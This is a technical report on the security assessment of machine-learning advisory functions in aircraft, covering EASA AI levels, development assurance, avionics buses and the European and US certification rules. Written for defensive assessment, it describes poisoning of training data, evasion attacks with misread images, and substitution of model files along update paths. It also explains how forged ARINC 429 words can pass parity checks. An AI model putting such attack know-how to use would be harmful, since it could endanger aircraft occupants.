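# Information security of AI-enabled avionics: how data links to aircraft systems change the integrity and threat assessment

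## Advisory functions, aircraft safety levels and the meanings of integrity

Avionics are the electronic systems of an aircraft, including its radios, navigation receivers, displays and flight computers, and the wiring that joins them. Manufacturers are now adding functions that use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by an engineer. Those closest to service are advisory functions, which give the crew information or a recommendation but do not themselves control the aircraft. An advisory function can stand alone, or it can read data from the aircraft, and even send data back, over an avionics data bus (the wiring and message rules by which aircraft computers exchange data). Information security deals with deliberate interference with those data. Each added link may give attackers another point of entry and may let the function's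 own errors reach other aircraft systems.

### Two advisory functions and EASA's AI levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked through two such functions in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. One is a visual landing guidance system from the Swiss company Daedalean, meant for small private aircraft flying by day in clear weather. A camera on the nose films the view ahead. Ordinary software prepares each image, and a neural network (a model with very many adjustable parameters) finds the runway and its corners. Ordinary software then uses the corners to compute the aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths that estimate from frame to frame, and calculates how far the aircraft is from a pre-set glide path. The pilot sees the deviations on a display, much as with a radio-based instrument landing system, along with an estimate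 of uncertainty. The system switches its output off when an image differs too much from the training images or the uncertainty is high.

EASA describes the camera as the system's only external sensor, but its breakdown of the functions shows that the system also receives GPS data, terrain elevation data and the phase of flight. A function that seems self-contained may therefore have several inputs.

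The other, smaller use case is a function that recognises radio frequencies in air traffic controllers' spoken instructions and suggests them to the pilot, who checks each one before accepting it. This should reduce workload, or help when the audio is poor. After accepting a frequency, the pilot could tune the radio by hand, or the system could send the frequency to the avionics automatically. EASA notes that these two designs need different levels of assessment. If the application can exchange data with the avionics, the pilot's check, data integrity and security all need further assessment. The use case does not specify what this further assessment should include.

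EASA sorts machine-learning systems by how much authority the human user keeps.

| AI level | What the system does | Authority of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the gathering or analysis of information | Full |
| 1B | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically, on decisions the user directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override on an alert | Limited |
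| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable |

By September 2026, EASA (2026) had also listed a Level 0 in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Level 0 covers automated information handling with no direct user and no link to a decision. EASA (2026) released guidance for Level 3 in June as part of a Proposed Issue 03, with comments open until 12 August.

Landing guidance is Level 1A because it supplies information without suggesting an action. The frequency suggestion is Level 1B because the pilot has a choice to make. It stays at 1B whether the pilot turns the knob or the system writes to the radio, since EASA holds that automatic action after a human decision can occur at Level 1 and does not affect the classification. The boundary with Level 2A is unclear, however. In the same document, EASA assigns Level 2A to an assistant that configures the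 aircraft for an approach after the pilot has decided on it, and it is hard to see how this differs in principle from a radio that tunes itself after the pilot has agreed. EASA's rule is to assume the higher level in case of doubt. Whichever level applies, it is a poor guide to security exposure, because it reflects who decides, and two installations at the same level can differ in whether any path runs from the model into the avionics.

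### Functions in certification in 2025 and 2026

Daedalean's traffic detector, PilotEye, is further along than its landing guidance. It uses a camera on the cowling and a neural network to detect aircraft, gliders, birds and parachutes, including traffic that carries no transmitter, and alerts the pilot. Under EASA's definitions, the system is Level 1A as long as it recommends no manoeuvre. According to Aerospace Testing International, its functions will integrate with any standards-based traffic display, so it is not a stand-alone device.

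In June 2025 the trade publication AIN (2025) expected EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify PilotEye together by the end of that year. That autumn *Daedalean PilotEye*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, reported that the project had passed two of four audits, that the third was due to start in the summer, and that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. The drone maker Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 and committed to continuing the civil work. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) still included PilotEye among the products it described in September. The public record does not yet show a certificate, so PilotEye is best treated as a function in certification.

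Decision aids are at an earlier stage. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reports on FOR-DEC AI, a tool from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise operational information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It belongs at Level 1B because it supports a choice between options. The tool was one of ten finalists, from fifty submissions, in a conference competition that EASA held in September 2026, and Ryan mentions no certification project.

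### Severity, probability and development assurance

A safety assessment starts with what happens to the aircraft when a function goes wrong. Engineers call this effect a failure condition and grade it by severity. The more severe the condition, the rarer it must be. For large aeroplanes, EASA and the FAA publish closely matching guidance to rule 25.1309 that expresses these limits as average probabilities per flight hour. Severity also determines the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously a company must develop the function.

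| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or higher workload, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B |
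| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |

A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour means one event in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 333 years to fly a billion hours.

The DAL exists because these probabilities cannot cover every cause of failure. EASA explains that conventional assessments treat only hardware as failing at random and do not assign failure rates to software. Software does not wear out, so any error in it is present from the start and appears whenever the right conditions arise. Disciplined development makes such errors less likely, and the required discipline increases with the severity of the consequences. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets 26 objectives for level D and 71 for level A. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the code. Level B also requires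 them to cover every outcome of every decision, and level A adds proof that each condition within a decision can independently change the outcome.

For now, EASA will not accept items at level A or B inside the machine-learning part of a system because, it says, operational experience is limited and methods for meeting the hardest objectives do not yet exist. For models trained on unlabelled data, the ceiling is level D. These limits are hard to reconcile with EASA's own example of a landing guidance system, which can contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous, because hazardous means level B on a large aeroplane. The conflict can be avoided on the lightest single-engined piston aeroplanes, for which the FAA's guidance AC 23.1309-1E (2011) relaxes the hazardous limit to 10⁻⁵ and specifies level C. It can also be avoided by adding an independent monitor that catches the model's errors,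 but the monitor would have to sit outside the machine-learning part, because EASA allows no reduction of level within it. PilotEye is intended to meet level C, according to AIN.

A data link affects the DAL by changing how severe a failure would be. EASA expects more severe failure conditions if the landing guidance feeds an autopilot instead of a display. The same model, making the same mistakes, could then need a higher DAL than EASA currently accepts.

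### How a trained model differs from ordinary avionics software

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau et al., 2021) explains why the usual assurance argument for software fails for machine learning. Current standards require engineers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Developers cannot specify every way a runway may look in rain, glare or haze, so they train a neural network on millions of images, and no one can trace the resulting parameters back to a requirement. The usual checks therefore cannot rule out unintended behaviour. Test coverage is also much weaker evidence, because a single image can exercise nearly every statement in the network's code and reveal almost nothing about how it will handle the next image. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) identifies two differences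 from ordinary software: data rather than instructions determine a learned component's behaviour, and learning is fundamentally a statistical process. A learned component does not necessarily change in flight. Daedalean's chief executive told AOPA that the company fixes PilotEye's network before installation and that the same input always gives the same output. AOPA's conclusion that the system is always predictable goes too far, because repeatable output on one image does not show how the network will respond to an untested one. For security, the main consequence is that the training data become part of the design, so someone who alters them (a poisoning attack) alters the product without changing its code.

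### Three meanings of integrity

Security specialists, navigation engineers and certification engineers all use the word "integrity", and they mean different things by it.

In information security, integrity means data integrity, the assurance that any change to the data, deliberate or accidental, will be detected. EASA records that Daedalean uses cryptographic checksums on its stored training images. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if the file does, so these checksums support integrity in this sense.

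Navigation engineers usually use "integrity" to describe a system's output. A system has high integrity if it very rarely presents a wrong value as valid. A misleading output is often worse than none, because a pilot may follow a plausible wrong indication but looks out of the window when the display goes blank. Integrity in this sense is a rate, and the limits in the severity table apply to it.

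Certification engineers also speak of "high-integrity software", and the railway and process industries have "safety integrity levels". In both terms, "integrity" refers to the rigour of development, which the DAL specifies in aviation.

A function can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a landing guidance system stores a glide path angle of 3.0 degrees, and someone with access to the file changes it to 2.5 degrees before the flight, undetected. Two nautical miles from the touchdown point, the aircraft should be about 194 metres up, but the display will show it on the path at about 162 metres, which is 32 metres too low. The code still meets its requirements, so its DAL is unaffected, but data integrity has failed and the output is misleading. If the file is unaltered but the model mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, the pilot also gets misleading guidance, even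 though all stored and transmitted data is intact. A checksum would detect the altered file, provided the attacker could not recompute it, but it would not detect the model's error.

### Faults and attacks

Delseny and colleagues take a fault to be the presumed cause of a change in a system's state that may lead to its failure. Random hardware faults have rates because many identical parts age under similar conditions. If a type of sensor fails 12 times in 6 million hours of service, its failure rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and will probably be much the same next year. The probabilities of independent faults multiply. If two independent units each have a 10⁻⁴ probability of failing in a given hour, the probability that both fail in that hour is 10⁻⁸, which is why aircraft carry duplicates.

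This reasoning does not apply to an attacker, who chooses the moment, watches how the defences respond and tries something else. Years without an attack may mean only that nobody has found a method yet, and once someone publishes one, every aircraft with the same equipment is exposed at once. Nor can the probabilities of losing each receiver be multiplied if one false radio signal deceives both. In that case the second receiver adds no protection, and the chance of losing both is the chance of the attack.

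Machine learning complicates the picture, because here engineers do try to put a rate on software error. The mathematics, as Vidot and colleagues set it out, takes this form:

Pr( |r − r̂| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here r̂ is the model's average error on its training sample and r is its average error over all the inputs it could meet. The margin ε depends on the complexity of the model, the size of the sample and δ, the accepted probability that the bound fails. EASA suggests using such bounds to estimate how often a model will fail in service, but warns that they describe averages and concedes that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis remains difficult. An average error rate doesn't measure how often an attacker can cause an error, because the attacker can choose the input. A model that misreads one runway image in 10,000 has an error rate of 10⁻⁴ when weather and geography determine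 which images it sees, but an attacker who can find one of the misread images and put it in front of the camera (an evasion attack) can cause the error nearly every time.

Aviation therefore assesses security separately from safety. Regulators call the security hazard intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. The assessor asks how hard an attack would be and what access, knowledge and equipment it would take, rather than how often a part breaks. Both assessments use the same severity scale, because guidance that is 32 metres too low is equally dangerous whether a memory chip or a person corrupted the angle. A safety effect caused by an attack is called a threat condition, and it gets the same severity grade as the matching failure condition.

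The safety engineers' list of failure conditions is a good place for a security assessor to start, but it may omit some combinations of faults because two independent parts would have to fail in the same hour. The assessor has to add those combinations back where one person can cause both failures.

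## Describing the connection: what the function reads, what it can send and who else can reach it

To tell whether one person could cause two failures at once, an assessor has to know which data paths the failures share. This requires an inventory of every interface through which data enter or leave the advisory function. The inventory also sets the function's security perimeter, the boundary that data may cross only at listed interfaces. *Joint Recommendations for Aviation Cybersecurity* (2022), from the American aerospace manufacturers' association AIA and the airline pilots' union ALPA, defines a system's attack surface as its untrusted interfaces. It recommends that designers identify all data that arrive from outside and inform the suppliers whose components will handle them.

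This work is still preventive. According to GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a July audit for the US Congress, no successful cyberattacks on avionics have been reported, but growing connections to other aircraft systems and the ground give attackers more opportunities.

### What to record for each interface

An advisory function's interfaces include its sensors, data buses, displays, controls, wireless links and maintenance ports, and every means of loading software, databases and trained models. *FAA Aircraft Systems Information Security Protection Overview* (Skaves, 2015) divides an aircraft's outside connections into two groups. The first is air traffic services, which include GPS, radio navigation beacons and data links with controllers. The second includes airport gate networks, the public internet, tablets, USB devices and maintenance laptops. Skaves, an FAA adviser giving his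 own opinion, would require a risk assessment for the second group. He would not ask each manufacturer or operator to evaluate threats to air traffic services, because government agencies manage them.

An inventory should still cover both groups. Skaves says the service provider's boundary ends at the transmission, so the antenna, receiver and display belong to the aircraft. AIA and ALPA add that an attacker can spoof the signals of older ground beacons without much difficulty, sending false ones that the receiver accepts as genuine.

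For each interface, the assessor records the direction, the source, the message type, the refresh interval and who can reach the other end. Direction needs checking because some exchanges that look one-way are two-way. Condor Engineering's *ARINC Protocol Tutorial* (2002) explains that a computer sending a file over ARINC 429, the most common civil bus, first transmits a request and then waits for the receiver to reply that it is clear to send. A unit that accepts files this way must have its own transmitter and a second pair of wires, so an inventory that shows such a transfer over a single one-way bus is incomplete.

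The data a function reads often originates beyond the device it is connected to. Position data, for example, may come from the flight management system, the computer that holds the route and guides the aircraft along it. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this system combines data from GPS, inertial sensors, air data sensors and a navigation database. It also exchanges flight plans with the ground through ACARS, a text data link. A false GPS signal or a corrupted database could therefore affect an advisory function that has no radio of its own.

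The assessor traces each path back to where data enter the aircraft and notes any checks along the way. In one arrangement that Skaves describes, a flight plan from the airline first appears on a cockpit display, and the crew must review it before transferring it to the flight management system.

The message type defines the units, range and resolution. One of the latitude messages that Condor Engineering lists has a resolution of 0.1 minute of arc, about 185 metres on the ground. That is fine enough for crossing an ocean but too coarse to tell a runway from the taxiway beside it. A function that has to identify the runway would need a message with finer resolution, perhaps from a different source.

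False data can last until the next update replaces it. The latitude message repeats every 250 to 500 milliseconds, so one false value would last half a second at most, and an attacker would have to keep sending false values to prolong the error. Navigation databases usually change every 28 days, so one successful alteration could last for weeks.

The entry for who can reach the other end should name people and their means of access, because a passenger, a mechanic, a supplier's employee and a stranger with a radio transmitter have very different opportunities. Trask, Movit and colleagues (2024) note in *ARINC 429 Cyber-vulnerabilities and Voltage Data in a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* that an attacker generally needs physical access to a wired bus. They do not count this as a security feature, because someone could pose as a technician or tamper with a unit before it is installed.

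### ARINC 429: one transmitter and a 32-bit word

ARINC 429 dates from 1977 and is found on most airliners. One unit transmits over a twisted pair of wires to as many as 20 receivers. According to AIM's *ARINC429 Specification Tutorial* (2010), receivers do not acknowledge ordinary messages, and a two-way exchange needs two pairs of wires. *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (Wool and Gilboa Markevich, 2020) explains that messages have no field for the sender's identity because each pair has only one transmitter. The receiver infers the source from the pair on which a message arrives.

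That inference can matter even for reading a message correctly. Condor Engineering lists label 102 as selected altitude when it comes from the flight management computer, but as battery current when it comes from another unit.

Each message is normally one 32-bit word. The table shows the fields for a selected altitude of 3,000 feet and then 2,000 feet, with a resolution of one foot. The selected altitude is the height the crew has chosen for the aircraft to reach or hold.

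| Bits | Field | Purpose | Ones at 3,000 ft | Ones at 2,000 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Label | Identifies the type of data, here 102 in octal | 2 | 2 |
| 9–10 | Source/destination identifier | Can distinguish between several sources or receivers | 0 | 0 |
| 11–29 | Data | Holds the value, with its sign in bit 29 | 7 | 6 |
| 30–31 | Sign/status matrix | Reports the source's condition, here normal | 2 | 2 |
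| 32 | Parity | Makes the total number of ones odd | 0 | 1 |
| | Total | | 11 | 11 |

In binary, 3,000 is 2,048 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 32 + 16 + 8, which puts seven ones in the data field. The label and status fields bring the total to eleven, which is already odd, so the parity bit is 0. If electrical noise flips one bit, the total becomes even and the receiver can detect that the word is damaged.

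If an attacker changes the altitude to 2,000 feet (1,024 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 16), the data field has six ones and the whole word has ten, so the parity check fails. But if the attacker also sets the parity bit to 1, the total is eleven again and the word passes. Some changes pass without altering the parity bit. For example, replacing the 2,048 in the original word with 1,024 gives 1,976 feet and keeps the number of ones the same.

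A message authentication code, a short value that only someone with a secret key can compute from the message, would be a better defence. But Wool and Gilboa Markevich point out that 19 data bits are typically too few for a secure code. Even a code that filled the whole field, leaving no room for the altitude, could have only 524,288 values. A fast ARINC 429 bus can carry about 2,800 words a second, so an attacker could try them all in just over three minutes. Trask and colleagues count 19 updates to the standard, the latest in 2019, none of which added encryption or authentication.

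The single-transmitter rule gives some protection. When Wool and Gilboa Markevich connected a second transmitter, the signal voltage halved and the genuine communication failed, so an attacker would normally have to disconnect or replace the original. Software alone also cannot turn a receiver into a transmitter, because the unit's wiring does not allow it. These limits do not protect against an attacker who controls the genuine transmitter, since the receivers will accept whatever it sends.

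### AFDX and MIL-STD-1553

AFDX, standardised as ARINC 664 Part 7, adapts ordinary Ethernet for aircraft. Computers connect to switches, which forward data in frames of up to 1,518 bytes. Each frame belongs to a virtual link, a fixed one-way path from one computer to one or more others. AIM's *AFDX Training* (2010) explains that a 16-bit number in the frame identifies the link, so a network can have up to 65,536 links. Every link has a maximum frame size and a minimum gap between frames, from 1 to 128 milliseconds. With a gap of 4 milliseconds, for example, a computer can send up to 250 frames a second on that link. The sending computer keeps to these limits and the switches enforce them. IEEE's *Virtual links* notes that congestion on one link therefore cannot cause frame losses on another.

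Each frame carries a four-byte checksum, which reveals damage in transit, and a one-byte sequence number, which reveals missing or repeated frames. The sender normally transmits every frame over two separate networks. The receiver accepts the first valid copy and discards any other with the same sequence number, as *Time-accurate Middleware for the Virtualization of Communication Protocols* (2018) describes. The receiver does not compare the two copies' contents. The second network protects against a broken cable or a failed switch, but not against a computer that sends the same false value over both. A well-formed false frame that arrived first could displace the genuine one.

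MIL-STD-1553, used mainly on military aircraft, connects many units to one shared two-way bus. A bus controller starts every exchange by commanding a unit to send or receive, and the other units transmit only in response. The latest version of the standard dates from 1978, before engineers were thinking about cyberattacks, according to *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus* (2017). Each word has a parity bit, and the designers' notes suggest monitoring the bus controller to help detect errors. But the units have no built-in way to verify where a command came from, so an attacker who took over the controller could direct all the traffic. A passive monitor can listen without transmitting, but an ordinary terminal needs a transmitter for its replies.

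In all three designs, error detection does not prove who sent a message. Parity bits, checksums and sequence numbers follow public rules, so anyone who can write a false message can also make it pass these checks. ACARS has the same weakness. Skaves says it has basic integrity checks but, in its usual form, does not authenticate the sender. Wool and Gilboa Markevich note that AFDX can carry modern cryptographic protection because it is based on Ethernet, but designers have to add it. In the inventory, a checksum should therefore count as protection against faults only.

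The type of bus also affects how much of the aircraft the assessor must examine. For one-way buses such as ARINC 429, Skaves thinks it is usually enough to assess the connected system. For a connection to AFDX on a highly integrated aircraft, he expects that the whole aircraft must be assessed in most cases. A company modifying an aircraft it did not build may then need data from the manufacturer.

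### Tablets and interface devices

Pilots use tablets, called electronic flight bags in this role, for charts, weather and performance calculations. A tablet could also run an advisory function or display its output. The tablet needs an aircraft interface device, which translates between it and the avionics bus, to receive the aircraft's position. In the industry standard that Skaves describes, this device has four ARINC 429 receivers and two transmitters. The tablet can use the device to read aircraft data and to send information to the cockpit printer and ACARS.

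The FAA must approve the design of the interface device because the device is part of the aircraft. It does not approve the design of a portable tablet, though an inspector reviews whether the tablet is suitable for use in operations. Certified equipment therefore exchanges data with a consumer computer that may also connect to the internet. When Skaves was writing, airlines had bought more than 40,000 iPads, and some let pilots also use them privately. The threats to tablets that Ghazanfari and colleagues list include malware, untrusted wireless networks, altered performance apps and attacks that spread from the tablet into the avionics. The inventory entry for a tablet should therefore include anyone who could get software onto it.

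If the connection is truly one-way, a compromised tablet can mislead the pilot but cannot put data on the bus. With a return path it can do both, so the assessment also has to cover the units that receive that data.

### Aircraft control, airline and passenger networks

The industry groups onboard networks into three domains. The aircraft control domain includes flight control computers, automatic flight guidance and the primary flight displays. The airline information services domain carries the airline's administrative messages, and the passenger domain provides entertainment and internet access. Skaves would require a risk assessment wherever a connection from outside air traffic services can write to the aircraft control domain. If the passenger domain is physically isolated from the other two, he sees no need to assess it at the aircraft level.

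He also warns that few aircraft, if any, match this model exactly. ACARS, which he places in the airline domain, carries messages from air traffic control as well as from the airline. All three domains may use the same wired technology. *Security and Performance Comparison of Different Secure Channel Protocols* (2016) says designers must then separate them physically or with strict firewalls and gateways. The assessor should record which method the aircraft uses, because a mistake in a firewall's settings can join two networks without any visible change, while joining networks on separate cables requires rewiring the aircraft.

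### A runway advisory in three versions

The inventory grows with the connection, as three versions of a hypothetical runway advisory illustrate. The advisory is a camera-based function for an airliner that uses ARINC 429. During an approach, a neural network processes the view ahead, and the function warns the crew if they are lined up with anything other than the runway they expect. All three versions would probably fall under EASA's Level 1A because the function recommends no manoeuvre.

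Version A takes only electrical power from the aircraft and has no data link to it. It identifies the runway by the painted number and markings and shows its advice on its own small display. The pilot enters the expected runway by hand, and a mechanic loads new models from a USB device.

Version B adds receive-only connections for position, heading and speed. It compares these data with a stored airport map to work out which runway or taxiway should be ahead, then checks the result against the camera image.

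Version C also sends alerts to the main cockpit displays. The runway in the controller's clearance arrives by data link, so the pilot no longer enters it by hand. Model updates arrive by data link too.

| Interface | Versions | Direction | Messages and refresh interval | Who could affect the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | A, B, C | In | Images, many per second | Anyone able to change the view ahead |
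| Own controls and display | A, B | In and out | Expected runway and advice, each approach | The crew |
| USB port | A, B, C | In | Software and models at each release; in B and C, maps every 28 days | Mechanics, and anyone able to alter the files |
| Position bus | B, C | In | Latitude and longitude, every 250–500 ms | Anyone able to spoof GPS or alter the navigation database |
| Heading and speed buses | B, C | In | Heading every 250–500 ms, airspeed every 100–200 ms | Mechanics and suppliers with access to the source units |
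| Display bus | C | Out | Alerts, when triggered | Anyone able to alter the function or its inputs |
| Clearance data link | C | In | Assigned runway, with each clearance | Anyone able to imitate the controller's messages |
| Update data link | C | In and out | Models at each release, with confirmation of receipt | Staff of the manufacturer and airline, and anyone who breaks into their systems |

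Version A is unconnected only in the sense that it exchanges no data with the avionics, since it still has a camera and a USB port. In version B, someone who has never been near the aircraft could affect the function by sending a false GPS signal. Version C opens a path from computers on the ground to the model, and another from the model to displays that the crew use for other tasks.

The versions also differ in which components their paths share. If clearances and model updates both reach version C through the same communications unit, an attacker who controls that unit could alter both. The assessor then could not treat a wrong clearance and a faulty model as independent events.

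### How inventories go wrong

Suppose version B gets its data through the interface device that Skaves describes. Its designers call the link read-only because their software never sends anything, but the device contains two transmitters. Software cannot turn a receiver into a transmitter, but if these transmitters are wired to the aircraft, only software prevents version B from sending. Skaves advises that, where one-way flow cannot be guaranteed, protections should address every possible source of data or interference on the bus. To support a read-only entry for ARINC 429, the assessor needs the wiring diagram and an inspection of the connectors. On AFDX the cables carry traffic both ways, so "read-only" describes how engineers have configured the network.

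Fault reporting can also invalidate the claim that version B is receive-only. AIA and ALPA note that most commercial aircraft have a central maintenance system that collects fault messages from onboard equipment. If version B reports its faults to that system, it sends data to the aircraft, even though no pilot sees those messages.

Maintenance ports are easy to forget because nobody uses them in flight. Developers may fit a connector for testing and leave it working in the finished product. GAO lists default ports and passwords, and a lack of separation between networks, among the weaknesses attackers have exploited in aviation incidents. In version A, files can enter only through the USB port, so a description that omitted it would make the function look almost unreachable.

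Leaving the update path out of the description is especially serious for machine learning, because the path delivers the model that determines how the function behaves. Mechanics can load many kinds of aircraft software and databases without removing the equipment. Skaves mentions portable loaders, wireless connections and websites as routes, and says that some aircraft, such as the Boeing 787, can receive software over the internet. Before it reaches the aircraft, a model may pass from the training computers to the manufacturer's server, then to the airline and finally to a USB device or data link, and someone could replace the file at any of these points. The description should also cover the update paths for maps and for terrain data like those in EASA's landing guidance example, because someone has to load them and keep them current.

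Even careful documents may not match the equipment. Trask and colleagues found that a ground proximity warning unit on their test bench sent more messages than the ARINC 429 standard indicated, and they say such departures from standards and interface documents are not uncommon. An assessor can find extra messages by recording the traffic on the actual aircraft and comparing it with the inventory. The assessor also needs to check the wiring, because a recording will not reveal a transmitter that sent nothing while it was being made.

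## Finding which security rules apply, and what they leave out for machine learning

An assessor who has listed a function's interfaces can work out which security rules apply to it. For large aircraft in Europe, the rules depend mainly on the kind of approval the applicant needs. In the United States, and under the usual standard for small aeroplanes, they depend on whether the design lets in data from outside the aircraft. EASA's AI levels don't affect which rules apply at this stage.

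| Case | Europe (EASA) | United States (FAA) |
|---|---|---|
| New large aeroplane | CS 25.1319, usually met through AMC 20-42 | Special conditions, if the design has novel outside connections |
| Modified large aeroplane | The same, including effects on systems already installed | Special conditions, if the modification adds outside connections |
| Small aeroplane | AMC 20-42, or ASTM F3532 if EASA accepts it | ASTM F3532, if the FAA accepts it |
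| Application on a portable tablet | Rules for the installed equipment it connects to, plus the airline's duties under Part-IS | Rules for the installed equipment, plus an inspector's review of the tablet's use |

### Large aircraft in Europe

In 2020 EASA added information security to its certification specifications, the technical requirements that an aircraft design must meet. DMD Solutions' *Cybersecurity Requirements for Airborne Systems* reproduces the two paragraphs of CS 25.1319, the requirement for large aeroplanes. Under paragraph (a), applicants must protect equipment, systems and networks from intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI) that could harm the aeroplane's safety, and show that they have identified and assessed the security risks and reduced them where necessary. Paragraph (b) requires instructions for maintaining the protections in service. Applicants have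 to consider equipment "separately and in relation to other systems", so their assessment must extend beyond the advisory function if it shares a bus with another system.

CS 25.1319 sets the aim, and EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes one accepted way to meet it. An applicant may use another way if EASA agrees. The AMC relies on three industry standards that EUROCAE in Europe and RTCA in the United States publish jointly under separate numbers. ED-202A (DO-326A, 2014) sets out the process, ED-203A (DO-356A, 2018) gives the methods, and ED-204 (DO-355, 2014) covers aircraft in service.

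The AMC applies to new aircraft types, to changes, and to supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to an existing type. Companies that did not build the aircraft often use a supplemental certificate, and many advisory functions will probably enter service this way. In comments EASA published on its original proposal, the Swiss civil aviation office warned that these companies might have difficulty getting the data they need from the manufacturer. The difficulty would be greatest where an AFDX connection extends the assessment to the whole aircraft.

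Equipment can also receive approval separately from the aircraft that will carry it, under a European Technical Standard Order. Its maker may assign a security assurance level to a security measure inside the equipment, which indicates how rigorously the measure was developed. The company responsible for the aircraft design can then take credit for that measure, depending on the aircraft's risk assessment.

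EASA makes no exception in the AMC for functions without a data link. The applicant must still assess such a function, though the assessment may be short because it is allowed to conclude that the system has no identifiable vulnerabilities. The result may not apply to another aircraft. For example, EASA says an attack with a major safety effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

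### Large aircraft in the United States

The FAA has no permanent equivalent of CS 25.1319. When a design has a novel feature that the ordinary rules do not cover, the agency writes special conditions for it, as it did for the Boeing 787-8 in 2007. Its *Special Conditions* for that aircraft explain that the aircraft's networks might be open to airline systems, satellite links, email and the internet. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), FAA policy statement PS-AIR-21.16-02 governs this practice, and the resulting conditions match CS 25.1319.

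A recent example is the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) for the Boeing 757-200, published on 1 June. Honeywell had applied in March 2025 to install a digital architecture that would open the aircraft's previously isolated networks, systems and databases to outside sources. The FAA's examples of such sources are airline networks, wireless devices, the internet, satellite communications and electronic flight bags. It set three conditions, each one sentence long:

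1. Honeywell must protect the aircraft's electronic systems from unauthorised access from outside, including access made possible by maintenance.
2. It must identify and assess security threats, and put effective protections in place.
3. It must give operators procedures for keeping the aircraft airworthy, including after later modifications that may affect the protections.

The FAA put the conditions into effect without first asking for comments, because it had already published essentially the same conditions several times and received no substantive comments. The conditions contain no severity scale or test method. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a blog post, explains that the FAA usually puts such detail in a separate document on how to comply.

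Because new outside connectivity prompts these conditions, the same advisory function could need different treatment on two 757s. On an unmodified aircraft, a function that added no outside connection would probably need no security conditions of its own. On an aircraft with Honeywell's architecture, the operator would have to check whether installing the function affected the approved protections.

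The FAA writes separate conditions for access from inside the aircraft. PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026) describes conditions that took effect on 18 June for Honeywell's modification of the Dassault Falcon 900EX. The design must isolate or protect its systems from unauthorised sources on board and prevent both inadvertent and malicious changes.

In August 2024 the FAA proposed a permanent rule that would make most of these one-off special conditions unnecessary. Flying's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards for Aircraft* reported that the rule would cover engines, propellers and transport-category aircraft, which it described as those with more than 19 passenger seats or a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds. The Aerospace Industries Association had expected a formal rule that year, but on 1 June 2026 Chemical Facility Security News reported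 that the FAA had not yet sent a final version to the White House budget office for approval. In July GAO still referred to the FAA's "current and proposed" certification processes, which it found included all the key practices it had identified for reducing cyber risks to avionics. The public record through July shows no final rule, so applicants should plan for special conditions and check the Federal Register before they settle the requirements with the FAA.

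### Small aeroplanes

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* (F3532, 2023) offers a lighter method for small aeroplanes. An applicant can use it only as far as the aviation authority accepts it.

The applicant first determines whether any information flows into the aeroplane. If information only flows out, a short statement in the certification plan is enough. Wireless links to portable devices and ports that people can reach without special tools need an assessment. ASTM also counts any new or updated means of loading software or databases as a connection. If version A of the runway advisory were built for a small aeroplane, its USB port would therefore bring it under the standard, even though version A exchanges no data with the avionics.

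If no attack could have an effect worse than major, the applicant only has to document the data flows and possible effects in a preliminary assessment, as long as the assessment's assumptions stay true as the design develops. If an attack could have hazardous or catastrophic effects, the applicant also has to choose protections, test them and assess the remaining risk. ASTM normally requires protection of "high" effectiveness against hazardous effects and "very high" effectiveness against catastrophic ones. An authority may allow less, depending on the aeroplane's assessment level, a ranking from I to IV that ASTM defines in another standard.

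| Assessment level | Protection against hazardous effects | Protection against catastrophic effects |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Moderate | Moderate |
| III | Moderate | High |
| IV | High | Very high |

Very high protection takes several security measures that work independently, use different designs and cannot pass an attack on to one another.

The exemption depends on the severity of the effect, not the development assurance level. FAA guidance accepts level C for a hazardous function on the lightest single-engined piston aeroplanes, but F3532 still requires the full security assessment because the effect is hazardous.

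### Tablet applications

A portable tablet is not part of the aircraft's approved design, so CS 25.1319 and the FAA's special conditions do not apply directly to an advisory application that runs on one. The FAA (in its 757 notice) and ASTM (in its definitions) both treat devices that people carry on board as outside the aircraft. The requirements do apply to the installed equipment that connects the tablet to the avionics, such as an aircraft interface device. The installer of that equipment has to show that the aircraft is safe from the tablet, regardless of who wrote the application.

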